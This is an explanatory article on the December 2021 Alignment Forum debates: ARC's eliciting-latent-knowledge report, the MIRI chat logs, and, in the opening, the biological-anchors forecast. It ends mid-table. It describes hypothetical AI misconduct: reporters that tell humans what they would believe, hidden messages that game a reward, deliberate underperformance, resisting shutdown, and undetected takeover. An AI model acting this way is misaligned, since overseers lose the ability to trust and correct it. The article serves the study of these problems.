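# The Alignment Forum in December 2021: eliciting latent knowledge, the MIRI conversations and the biological anchors debate

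## What was posted that month, and by whom

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, because people may be unable to correct or stop such a system if it pursues a goal they did not intend. The AI Alignment Forum is a website where many of these researchers publish and argue.

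Three debates ran on the Forum in December 2021, and people in the field still cite them. The first was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, had just published a report on it. In the second, a series of chat logs, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AGI, argued with more hopeful colleagues about how hard alignment is and how suddenly AGI will arrive. The third was about Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She had based it on quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain does, and Yudkowsky thought her method provided no information about the date.

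### The Forum and LessWrong

The Forum opened in 2018. The team behind LessWrong, a larger public web forum for rationality, philosophy and AI, built and maintains it. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* names the team's organisation as Lightcone Infrastructure and dates the launch announcement to 29 October 2018. In the site's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team explained that journals and conferences might once have served to get researchers talking, but a forum with immediate publication and readers' ratings seemed more promising for a field that had not settled on its basic methods. By the Forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

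Only 50 to 100 members could publish on the Forum without review, and working on alignment for a living was not enough to qualify. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope that a Forum member or an administrator would promote the piece. Since August 2021 they had also had an easier option, which was to submit it directly to the Forum and wait a few days for a decision. Some users found the selection of members opaque. In reply to one complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator wrote that the Forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to choose new members itself, in rounds of invitations.

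The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a codebase and a database. Posts on the Forum also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. The Forum shows only replies that its members wrote or promoted. Each post has a general score and a separate Forum score. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a dialogue that attacks Cotra's method, has a general score of 156, a Forum score of 50, and 144 comments.

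No journal referee read any of this material before it was posted. Readers reviewed it publicly afterwards, and some of the best objections are in the comment threads. In his reply to Yudkowsky's dialogue, Holden Karnofsky recommended the comments under it and said he would mostly not repeat them.

### AI at the end of 2021

Everyone in these debates used GPT-3 as a reference point. It was a language model, released by OpenAI in 2020, that continued whatever text a user gave it. Programmers could build products on it, but most of the public had never used anything like it, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. According to the summary of the logs by MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, Paul Christiano held that GPT-3 was already in essence the technology for AGI and needed only decades of steady scaling. Yudkowsky suspected that the same design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall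 not very far beyond GPT-3.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 by gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern neural networks. A neural network is a long mathematical formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training starts from random values. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples (for GPT-3, passages of text in which it had to predict each next word) and calculates one number, the loss, which is larger the worse the predictions were. Calculus then yields, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the computer shifts all the parameters a little in that direction:

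θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η a small step size. The computer repeats this step many thousands of times, each time with the next batch. Developers choose the examples and the loss, but they do not write the procedure the network uses and cannot easily read it off the parameters afterwards. A model may therefore end up with information that its developers have no straightforward way to extract.

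Training computation is the total arithmetic done to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training computation matters for forecasting because anyone who can estimate how much AGI would need, and extrapolate the price of computing, developers' budgets and the efficiency of algorithms, can work out when somebody will be able to afford it.

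A forecast is usually a probability distribution over years, which people in the field call a timeline, but they tend to quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long essay on the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives three points from Cotra's 2020 distribution for "transformative AI", her term for AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median was therefore 2052, which both critics and admirers often quoted as though it were the whole forecast. But an arrival in, say, 2035 would not by itself show that her distribution was a bad one, and she also left a chance of more than 20% that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never.

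### The people and their organisations

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he co-founded in 2000. In 2021 it was known for mathematical research on alignment and for its leaders' pessimism. Nate Soares, then its executive director, moderated the first conversations, and his colleague Rob Bensinger edited and posted the series (Bensinger, *2021 MIRI Conversations*). Since 2024 MIRI has put most of its effort into public communication and policy, and it argues for an international halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability.

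Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, having earlier led the alignment team at OpenAI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions his OpenAI role but expresses doubt that his later, highly mathematical research will help with real systems. In 2021 ARC did only theoretical work. It later added a team to test AI models for dangerous capabilities, led by Beth Barnes, who also commented in the chat logs. That team became a separate organisation in 2023 and is now called METR. Christiano left for a post in the US government in 2024, and ARC has continued the theoretical work.

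Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Alexander wrote that it had $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field. It had asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, for the forecast to help plan its grants, and Alexander expected her 169-page report to affect millions of dollars of them. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and continues to fund work on AI risk.

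Yudkowsky's other main opponents worked elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Richard Ngo as newly at OpenAI, Rohin Shah at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Carl Shulman at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI risk research, joined some of the talks.

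Several people took part in more than one of the three discussions. Christiano debated Yudkowsky over several months and wrote the ELK report with Cotra and Mark Xu of ARC (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge*). Cotra had also written the disputed forecast, and took part in two of the logs. Xu commented on Yudkowsky's dialogue, explaining why progress in algorithms might be regular enough to extrapolate. Christiano, Cotra, Ngo and Shulman commented there too. Karnofsky, whose organisation had commissioned the forecast, defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky 2021) and added remarks to one of the later logs.

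Even the Forum's reading list for newcomers came from the same circle. It recommended four introductory series. Christiano, Shah and Ngo, with whom Yudkowsky was arguing, had each written one, and his MIRI colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had written the fourth together. The overlap made the debates efficient, since the participants knew one another's positions well. It also means that agreement between, for instance, Christiano and Cotra does not count as two independent judgments.

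### The calendar

Most of the conversations took place on a private Discord server in September and early October 2021, but the logs only began to appear in mid-November. MIRI's index of the series arranges them by the dates of the conversations, which is why accounts of the debate sometimes place it in the wrong season. GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative reader for LessWrong, dates the first Christiano log to 22 November and the next one, with Cotra, to 25 November. MIRI (2021) posted the exchange with Shulman on its own blog on 4 December. The list of posts under GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* dates the ELK report to 14 December. The posting dates of the last three logs are in the episode notes of an audio version, *2021 MIRI Conversations* (Barnett, 2025).

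Two related pieces preceded the series. One was *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited group chat from early September in which Yudkowsky told a mostly anonymous audience that the field had made almost no progress on alignment and that he had no promising research idea. The other was a set of comments by Soares on philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI. Soares put the chance of AGI by 2070 at around 85%.

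| Posted | Post | Conversation held, or text dated |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2021 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September |
| Mid-November | Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September |
| 22 November | Yudkowsky and Christiano on Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September |
| 25 November | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September |
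| Late November | Soares, Tallinn and Yudkowsky on AGI cognition | 18–20 September |
| 1 December | Yudkowsky's dialogue against the biological anchors forecast | 19 October |
| 4 December (MIRI's blog) | Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September |
| Early December | Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, continued | 22–24 September |
| Early December | Group conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October |
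| 14 December | The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues | December |
| 23 December | Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky's dialogue | December |
| **Early 2022** | ARC's prize for ELK proposals | – |
| 21 February 2022 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | 4 October |
| 23 February | Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November |
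| 28 February | Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November |

Every conversation had ended before the ELK report came out, so nothing in the logs is a response to it. The last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky could include responses to readers' comments, because it ran until 27 November, when readers had been commenting on the earlier logs for more than a week.

The posts of early 2022 belong to the same debates. ARC had failed to find a training method for ELK that survived its own worst-case tests, and it offered money for outside proposals on terms set out in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists four closing logs: the three from late February and Ngo's write-up of his own views. It also invites readers to a question session on LessWrong that same week with Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano, Ngo and Shah.

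Each debate had its own standard of evidence. The ELK report proposed one training method after another and rejected each after describing a single conceivable case in which it would fail. In the logs, Yudkowsky and his opponents questioned each other's reasoning live and tried, with mixed success, to find predictions about the near future on which they disagreed. Cotra built a quantitative model that turned estimates of computation into a probability for each year, and people argued over whether its inputs had anything to do with how AGI would come about.

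## Eliciting latent knowledge, argued by counterexample

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues use one imaginary example throughout the ELK report, in which an AI guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The building is full of sensors and machinery. The action sequences that would stop a skilled thief are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can only judge the camera footage. The core of the AI is the predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The AI tests many sequences on the predictor and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to human judges.

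Footage can look good when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief put up a screen that shows the camera an untouched room. The predictor could forecast such footage correctly only if its calculations took account of the swap or the screen. The authors say that it "knows" about the tampering in an informal sense, meaning that some feature of its computation tracks the fact and makes its forecasts more accurate. Extra cameras would help only until the system found a sequence that fooled those too. The authors wanted a way to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

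They therefore attach a reporter to the predictor, which shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell from the footage exactly what happened. Developers would then hope it keeps answering correctly in cases people cannot judge.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human concepts. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would reply as follows:

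| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsy, visible tampering | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no viewer could detect | No | No | Yes |

People cannot label the last row correctly, so it cannot go into the training data. The two reporters have the same loss on everything else, so gradient descent could produce either. If the labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

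To make the difference exact, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, in which known variables can be used to infer unknown ones. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the human's terms. The human simulator copies only the actions and the footage into the human's net, then infers the rest as the human would.

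### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents its research as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which this training would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter there after all, but cannot object merely that the world is unlikely. The breaker has to show an unambiguous failure, in which the model understands the question but gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to give a better one.

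Christiano and his co-authors gave two main reasons for such a strict standard. A method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, when there would be little time to find another, and researchers cannot observe that failure in today's weaker models. They also thought the worst case might be easier to work on, because researchers can test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

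### Better training data

The builder first proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of them and concludes that nobody tampered. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore gets the answer wrong in training.

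The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator. It still reasons only with human concepts, but it in effect checks all hundred vulnerabilities, so its answers match the operator's labels. The simulator fails later, when the AI exploits a property of transistors to corrupt the camera's memory through physics no human understands.

If human understanding is the limit, AI assistants could extend it. Christiano had worked on proposals for this, including debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, and amplification, in which people with AI help split a task into parts small enough to check. The ELK report grants that all of this works, but the breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with less computation than any process of human-style science. Training a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's model of protein structure, to predict how a protein folds might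 take a fraction of the computation needed to train a model that can also explain why. The report accepts only solutions that need little more computation than the unsafe system itself. With so little extra computation, human understanding could stay behind the predictor's.

The builder then proposes imitative generalization, which skips science and uses the computer to search for a better human model. The computer looks for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let people, with AI help, predict the footage best. People adopt the improved net and label the data with it. But the best net might contain no variable that means "diamond" or "robber". The authors compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. We could run it and predict everything but not know which of its numbers represent a diamond.

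This is an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world. The authors call finding the right correspondence "ontology identification", and most of the report is about it. They could not tell whether it made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Penalties on the reporter

Since better data alone did not separate the two reporters, the authors turned to their internal structure. They added a penalty to the loss:

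total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters answer the training questions perfectly, so the penalty alone decides between them.

Penalising complexity is a natural proposal, but beyond some point it favours the human simulator over the translator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. However, the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and those definitions can get longer as the predictor's model grows. If the predictor computes with atoms or fields, even "how many people are in the room?" may need a very long definition.

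Penalising computation time looks better at first, because the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But the breaker supposes that the training questions need only easy inference in the human's net. The simulator then needs a modest, constant amount of computation, while the translator needs more as the predictor grows. Harder questions would not necessarily help, because both reporters might fail on some of them, such as questions about an encrypted message. *Eliciting latent knowledge* leaves open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage.

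The next penalty targets reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late, because the predictor computes the diamond's location before the final footage. The breaker responds with a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond permanently, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though whether the robber will steal it is not yet determined. A reporter that stops computing as early as possible will therefore answer "safe".

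A translator also depends on how its predictor represents the world, and would produce gibberish if that representation changed, whereas the human simulator needs only the footage and would work with many predictors. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore considers a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter works. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a huge simulation that follows a few physical laws would.

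The last idea is to compare answers across many inputs. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating a viewer. The breaker answers that a bad reporter could be optimised to look consistent under every check people can apply, and that this might still be easier than translating. "Eliciting latent knowledge" calls this argument far from watertight. It suggests that a consistency check might still favour the translator, especially alongside a penalty on computation time. It also describes the many-predictors penalty as promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which it takes to be the usual case.

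By the end, Christiano and his co-authors were no longer sure that ELK had a fundamental obstacle rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance that major progress would change their picture of the problem within a year. His co-authors had different views.

### The prize

In January 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample listed so far. To win, a proposal only had to force the breaker to assume something new about the world, even if it did not solve ELK.

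In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). Karnofsky would have received $15,000 more, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives the final count as 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and all the main families of ideas failed on some counterexample.

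The most popular winning idea was to make the reporter useful to another AI. When a thief hacks the camera perfectly, the footage is the same as if the diamond were safe, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both cases. The translator's answers differ, so they carry more information about the predictor's internal state. One could train a second model to guess that state from the reporter's answers and reward the reporter when the guesses are good.

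However, a reporter could earn the reward by hiding messages in its wording. To prevent this, contestants restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. ARC then supposed that the reporter hides its message in facts the footage doesn't settle. The reporter describes a world that a viewer would find plausible but that also encodes the message, perhaps through what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The footage also doesn't settle whether anyone tampered with the camera. ARC paid the contestants because it considered its counterexample to rely on a substantial new assumption.

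Sam Marks, who won the largest award of the first round, proposed making the reporter continuous. In a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it rises between two frames. The events in the room are almost the same from one theft to the next, and so are the translator's answers, but the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then a safe diamond. Training could penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has changed only slightly. This fails if small changes in that state can represent large changes in the world. For example, a predictor that stored its knowledge as sentences could reverse a fact by inserting the word "not". The translator's answers would then jump too, perhaps more often than the simulator's.

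### Objections to the method

A method that fails in one conceivable world may still work in ours. ARC admitted when it announced the prize that its bad cases "may or may not come up in practice". It argued that nobody should have to rely on luck with very powerful systems, and that a sound method ought to handle simple cases like the Bayes net anyway. I think this is a good defence of searching for a worst-case solution, but not evidence that ordinary training will fail.

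A hypothetical counterexample refutes the claim that a training method is safe no matter what gradient descent produces. Estimating how likely gradient descent is to produce a human simulator in a real network requires experiments.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also acknowledged that real models are much messier than Bayes nets, but expected the mess to make honest reporting harder. Many machine-learning researchers had objected that alignment theory lacks feedback from reality. The report accepted much of this concern, but argued that the game provides its own feedback because the breaker either finds a counterexample to a strategy or doesn't. This feedback is weaker than an experiment's, because the same few people judged which worlds were plausible in both the report and the contest.

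Others doubted that ELK is the core of alignment. Optimists expected either that training on easy questions would work, or that weaker and more controllable AIs would solve the problem before it became serious. "Eliciting latent knowledge" did not rule out either possibility, but was meant to find a plan in case both hopes failed. It argued that if people could always find out what an AI's plan would do, they could reward the AI for good outcomes instead of good-looking ones. It conceded that this would not be enough by itself, because a model trained on a perfect reward might still behave well in training and seek power afterwards, but suggested that similar penalties might help there too.

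### From the report to 2026

ARC did not find a worst-case solution in 2022. Late that year it turned to heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In the SmartVault example, such an argument would explain that the forecast footage shows a diamond throughout the training data because the diamond is there. The system would raise an alarm if the footage later showed a diamond for some other reason, without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones.

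Other researchers studied real language models. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, for a pattern that behaves like truth, in that it gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Their method used no correct answers as labels and was on average more accurate than the models' own replies. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) showed that many patterns other than truth meet the same condition. When a text included a character's opinion, the method could detect the opinion instead of the truth, much as a human simulator would.

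Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), which repeats the experiment on a different kind of network, summarises their finding that a simple linear probe fitted only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers from the activations on prompts with it. This is encouraging for training on easy cases, but the experimenters had planted the errors and knew the right answers, so the test did not involve knowledge beyond human concepts.

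The same limit applies to newer figures. *MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for locating and testing knowledge inside a model, and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's reply was wrong or evasive. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes training a model under several levels of oversight, then asking it to behave as if under an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal among the prize entries, and worried that a model trained on labelled levels of oversight may behave badly at a level that never occurred in training.

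Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the original argument into a theorem. They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest if, for every alternative y′,

P(Y = y | o) ≥ P(Y = y′ | o)

where P stands for the AI's own beliefs and o for what it observes. Suppose that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Suppose also that the training method is indifferent between all AIs that perform optimally in training. Then it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every optimal AI is a simulator.

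The theorem does not show that dishonesty is likely, because gradient descent finds some networks more readily than others that score equally well, and this bias might favour honesty. The proof also assumes that the AI and its developers share the same variables, which removes the ontology mismatch, and the paper includes no tests on real models. The theorem does support ARC's 2022 advice to contestants that better data would probably not suffice and that training has to take account of a model's internal structure.

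ARC still works on that structure. Its researchers have proposed a "matching sampling principle", described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, which holds that analysing how a system works should give estimates at least as good as those from running it on random inputs. Critics doubt that the approach will catch deception. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an explanation would have to cover a model's scheming even where the scheming contributes nothing to its performance, without also spending effort on countless other irrelevant details.

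Christiano has since returned to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he set out a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour in new situations, and build a better loss function from the predictions. The plan works only if explaining a network is not much harder than training it, which he considered less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In the comments he added that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

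A reader there asked how such explanations would reveal that a chess-playing AI had decided not to play well. Christiano answered that its estimated chance of winning would be lower in those games. He expected an AI's attempt to take control to show up similarly, because the estimated chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong should jump when the attempt begins. This would not work for a takeover that no investigation would uncover. To handle that case, he wrote, researchers still have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe and not only to the observations, the difficulty that the SmartVault's camera was meant to illustrate.

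## The MIRI conversations, argued in live debate

### How to read the logs

MIRI published the conversations almost exactly as the participants typed them. Its editors fixed typos, moved some messages next to the remarks they answered, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited. In the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked for several hours with Soares as moderator. Soares called breaks, pointed out disagreements worth pursuing, and asked for paraphrases. Between sessions, Ngo wrote summaries in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected them in the margin.

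The corrections are often more informative than the chat. When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that he had been describing the current course, which people could still change. He also asked readers not to call anything in the log his "main" argument, because he had picked his points to answer Ngo's questions.

A transcript like this is good evidence of what each person claimed, conceded and misunderstood about the other's position, but poor evidence about AI itself. Yudkowsky said several times that he could not convey the reasons for some of his central beliefs without "homework exercises" that he had not managed to devise, so readers cannot check those reasons.

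### From pivotal acts to consequentialism

Ngo began optimistically, suggesting that people might never have to align an arbitrarily powerful AI by themselves, because at some point weaker AIs would do most of the work.

Yudkowsky replied that there would be little time. He expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would make its system more powerful until it destroyed the world. He argued that somebody therefore had to use an early AGI for a pivotal act, an action that prevents any later AGI from destroying the world. His example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He chose it to show how drastic the act must be, and said he had a different one in mind, for which an AGI would be easier to align but which would be just as unacceptable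 politically.

If people could think of a workable pivotal act that needed no AGI, they could start on it today. So the AGI has to come up with a plan that people can't. In Yudkowsky's view, this means searching over possible courses of events and choosing the one that scores highest, which he called consequentialism. A cat does a little of this, since its movements tend to end with a caught mouse wherever the mouse runs. The term covers anything that reliably steers towards an outcome, whether or not it has feelings or ambitions.

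Ngo asked about an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought it might be somewhat safer, but he objected that somebody could give it the real situation as a hypothetical, and that people could not check a plan too complicated for them to have devised.

Soares tried to explain why a plan that works must be consequentialist in this sense. Suppose a plan involves trading five oranges for two apples and later trading them for four oranges. This loses an orange for nothing, and a long plan full of such losses fails to reach its goal. A plan without them looks as if it follows one consistent set of preferences, but the mathematics doesn't determine which preferences those are. Training doesn't determine them either, since it selects systems for impressive results. In the last log, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed Shah's summary of the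 argument, which adds that a system can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on and gains power.

Soares then compared a powerful plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. The laser has to refocus its beam in fog and redirect it when a mirror gets in the way. Shutting the AI down is like the fog, and trying to change its goal is like the mirror. Developers would be asking for a plan that gets around every obstacle except their own interventions.

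Yudkowsky called this a good analogy. He added that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent days trying to design systems that would let people shut them down without steering people into doing so, and that every design had failed. The analogy shows why a system that can plan would not automatically be open to correction, but not how strongly a trained network would resist. Yudkowsky claimed only that such resistance was a strong default, since he said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He and Soares still held to the argument in 2025, when they published it as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

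### Ngo's case for narrower systems

Ngo thought that humans were a misleading example, because evolution shaped them to survive and compete for power, and hardly at all to do science. An AI that matches Einstein at science should therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He imagined an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be brilliant at interpreting the data but forget what it was doing after a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. According to MIRI's index of the logs, he later wrote that narrow AI should become superhuman at many types of scientific research, and he was hopeful about rewarding systems for bounded tasks.

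Yudkowsky answered that nobody can train a system to drive red cars well without also making it nearly able to drive blue ones. Natural selection rewarded chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, but the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. He made an exception for pure mathematics, where a machine might prove a hard theorem by combining a very wide search with many memorised shallow patterns. If a proof could save the world, he would switch to that research at once, but he knew of no pivotal act that proofs alone could accomplish. He thought alignment research was close to the opposite extreme, because it required an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in detail.

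Ngo also suggested gentler pivotal acts. AI might monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to trust each other in a joint project, or it might produce evidence of the danger strong enough to frighten leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky thought governments would not agree to sufficient monitoring. He also thought producing the evidence would require superhuman persuasion, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

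When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo questioned the concept of consequentialism. He suspected that, like recursive self-improvement, it was an abstraction that was sound in the extreme case but a poor guide to what would happen first. Yudkowsky had relied on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution, much like the industrial one (Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells the story). Deep learning then produced large gains from sheer computation, before any AI was improving itself. Ngo later asked for successful advance predictions, to help him tell a crisp abstraction from an evocative metaphor.

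Yudkowsky said that his 2008 argument had been correct about self-improvement, but that something else had happened first. He agreed that another surprise might come before AGI, but said that counting on one that made AI safe was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched. He put the chance of such a surprise below 10%. On predictions, he compared consequentialism to calculus, which isn't expected to predict the planets' motion on its own but applies if they move in a way it describes. This is a reasonable answer, but he still has to show that the first dangerous AIs will fit his description closely, which Ngo doubted.

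Later events have not settled this. AI systems now prove theorems that people could not, and none has tried to take over the world as a result. Ngo expected that, but Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for it. Ngo's hope is vulnerable to commercial pressure. The AI scientist he imagined was safe partly because nobody had trained it to pursue a goal for weeks, but customers want AI agents that can work for longer, and developers have since worked hard to build them.

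### Gradual change or a sudden jump

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that this is frightening. But he expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, while he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, researchers could practise on systems that are only slightly dangerous. The alignment dispute therefore depends partly on how sudden takeoff is, where takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI.

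Christiano had argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". As a test of this view, the essay predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At the 3–4% that was normal when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay, doubling takes about twenty years.

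His basic reason was that a slightly worse AI will exist before an incredibly powerful one and will already be transforming the economy. Anyone who could pay for an AI able to take over the world could have built a very profitable one six months earlier for half as much. He thought progress jumps mainly where few people have been trying. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo looked sudden because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. With AGI, the whole industry would be competing to build it.

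He expected AI to take over AI research in the same gradual way. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as before. The next doubling of speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals keep halving, their sum is finite:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

So Christiano's "slow" takeoff could be over about a year after that point. It is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's, which might take days.

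Yudkowsky thought the essay kept assuming that small changes in design have small effects. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of our impact. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold in ten thousand generations. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold only a month or an hour after a version that was almost good enough.

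He also did not expect to see warning signs in the economy. He argued that governments, which take years to approve a vaccine that scientists can design in a day, would delay AI products too. World output could therefore stay on trend until an AI that no longer needed permission killed everyone. He also doubted that investors would know which projects to fund, because the builders of the first aeroplane and the first atomic pile worked away from where most of the money was going.

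Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the disagreement a few days later, and Christiano still maintained that Yudkowsky overestimated the jump AlphaGo had made. Shulman joined on 21 September. MIRI's index summarises his contribution as a follow-up on trend lines, AI's economic effects and scaling laws. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss regularly varies with its size, data and computation. These trends are good evidence that the loss will keep falling, but they do not show at what loss a model acquires a particular ability. Yudkowsky had already told Christiano that the fatal technique might at first do nothing unusual on the tasks people were measuring.

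### Looking for a bet

Christiano wanted to bet. He was tired of hearing that events kept surprising people with his views, and said that Yudkowsky should either predict something in advance or stop claiming credit afterwards. They tried several subjects:

| Subject | Christiano's forecast | Yudkowsky's forecast | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
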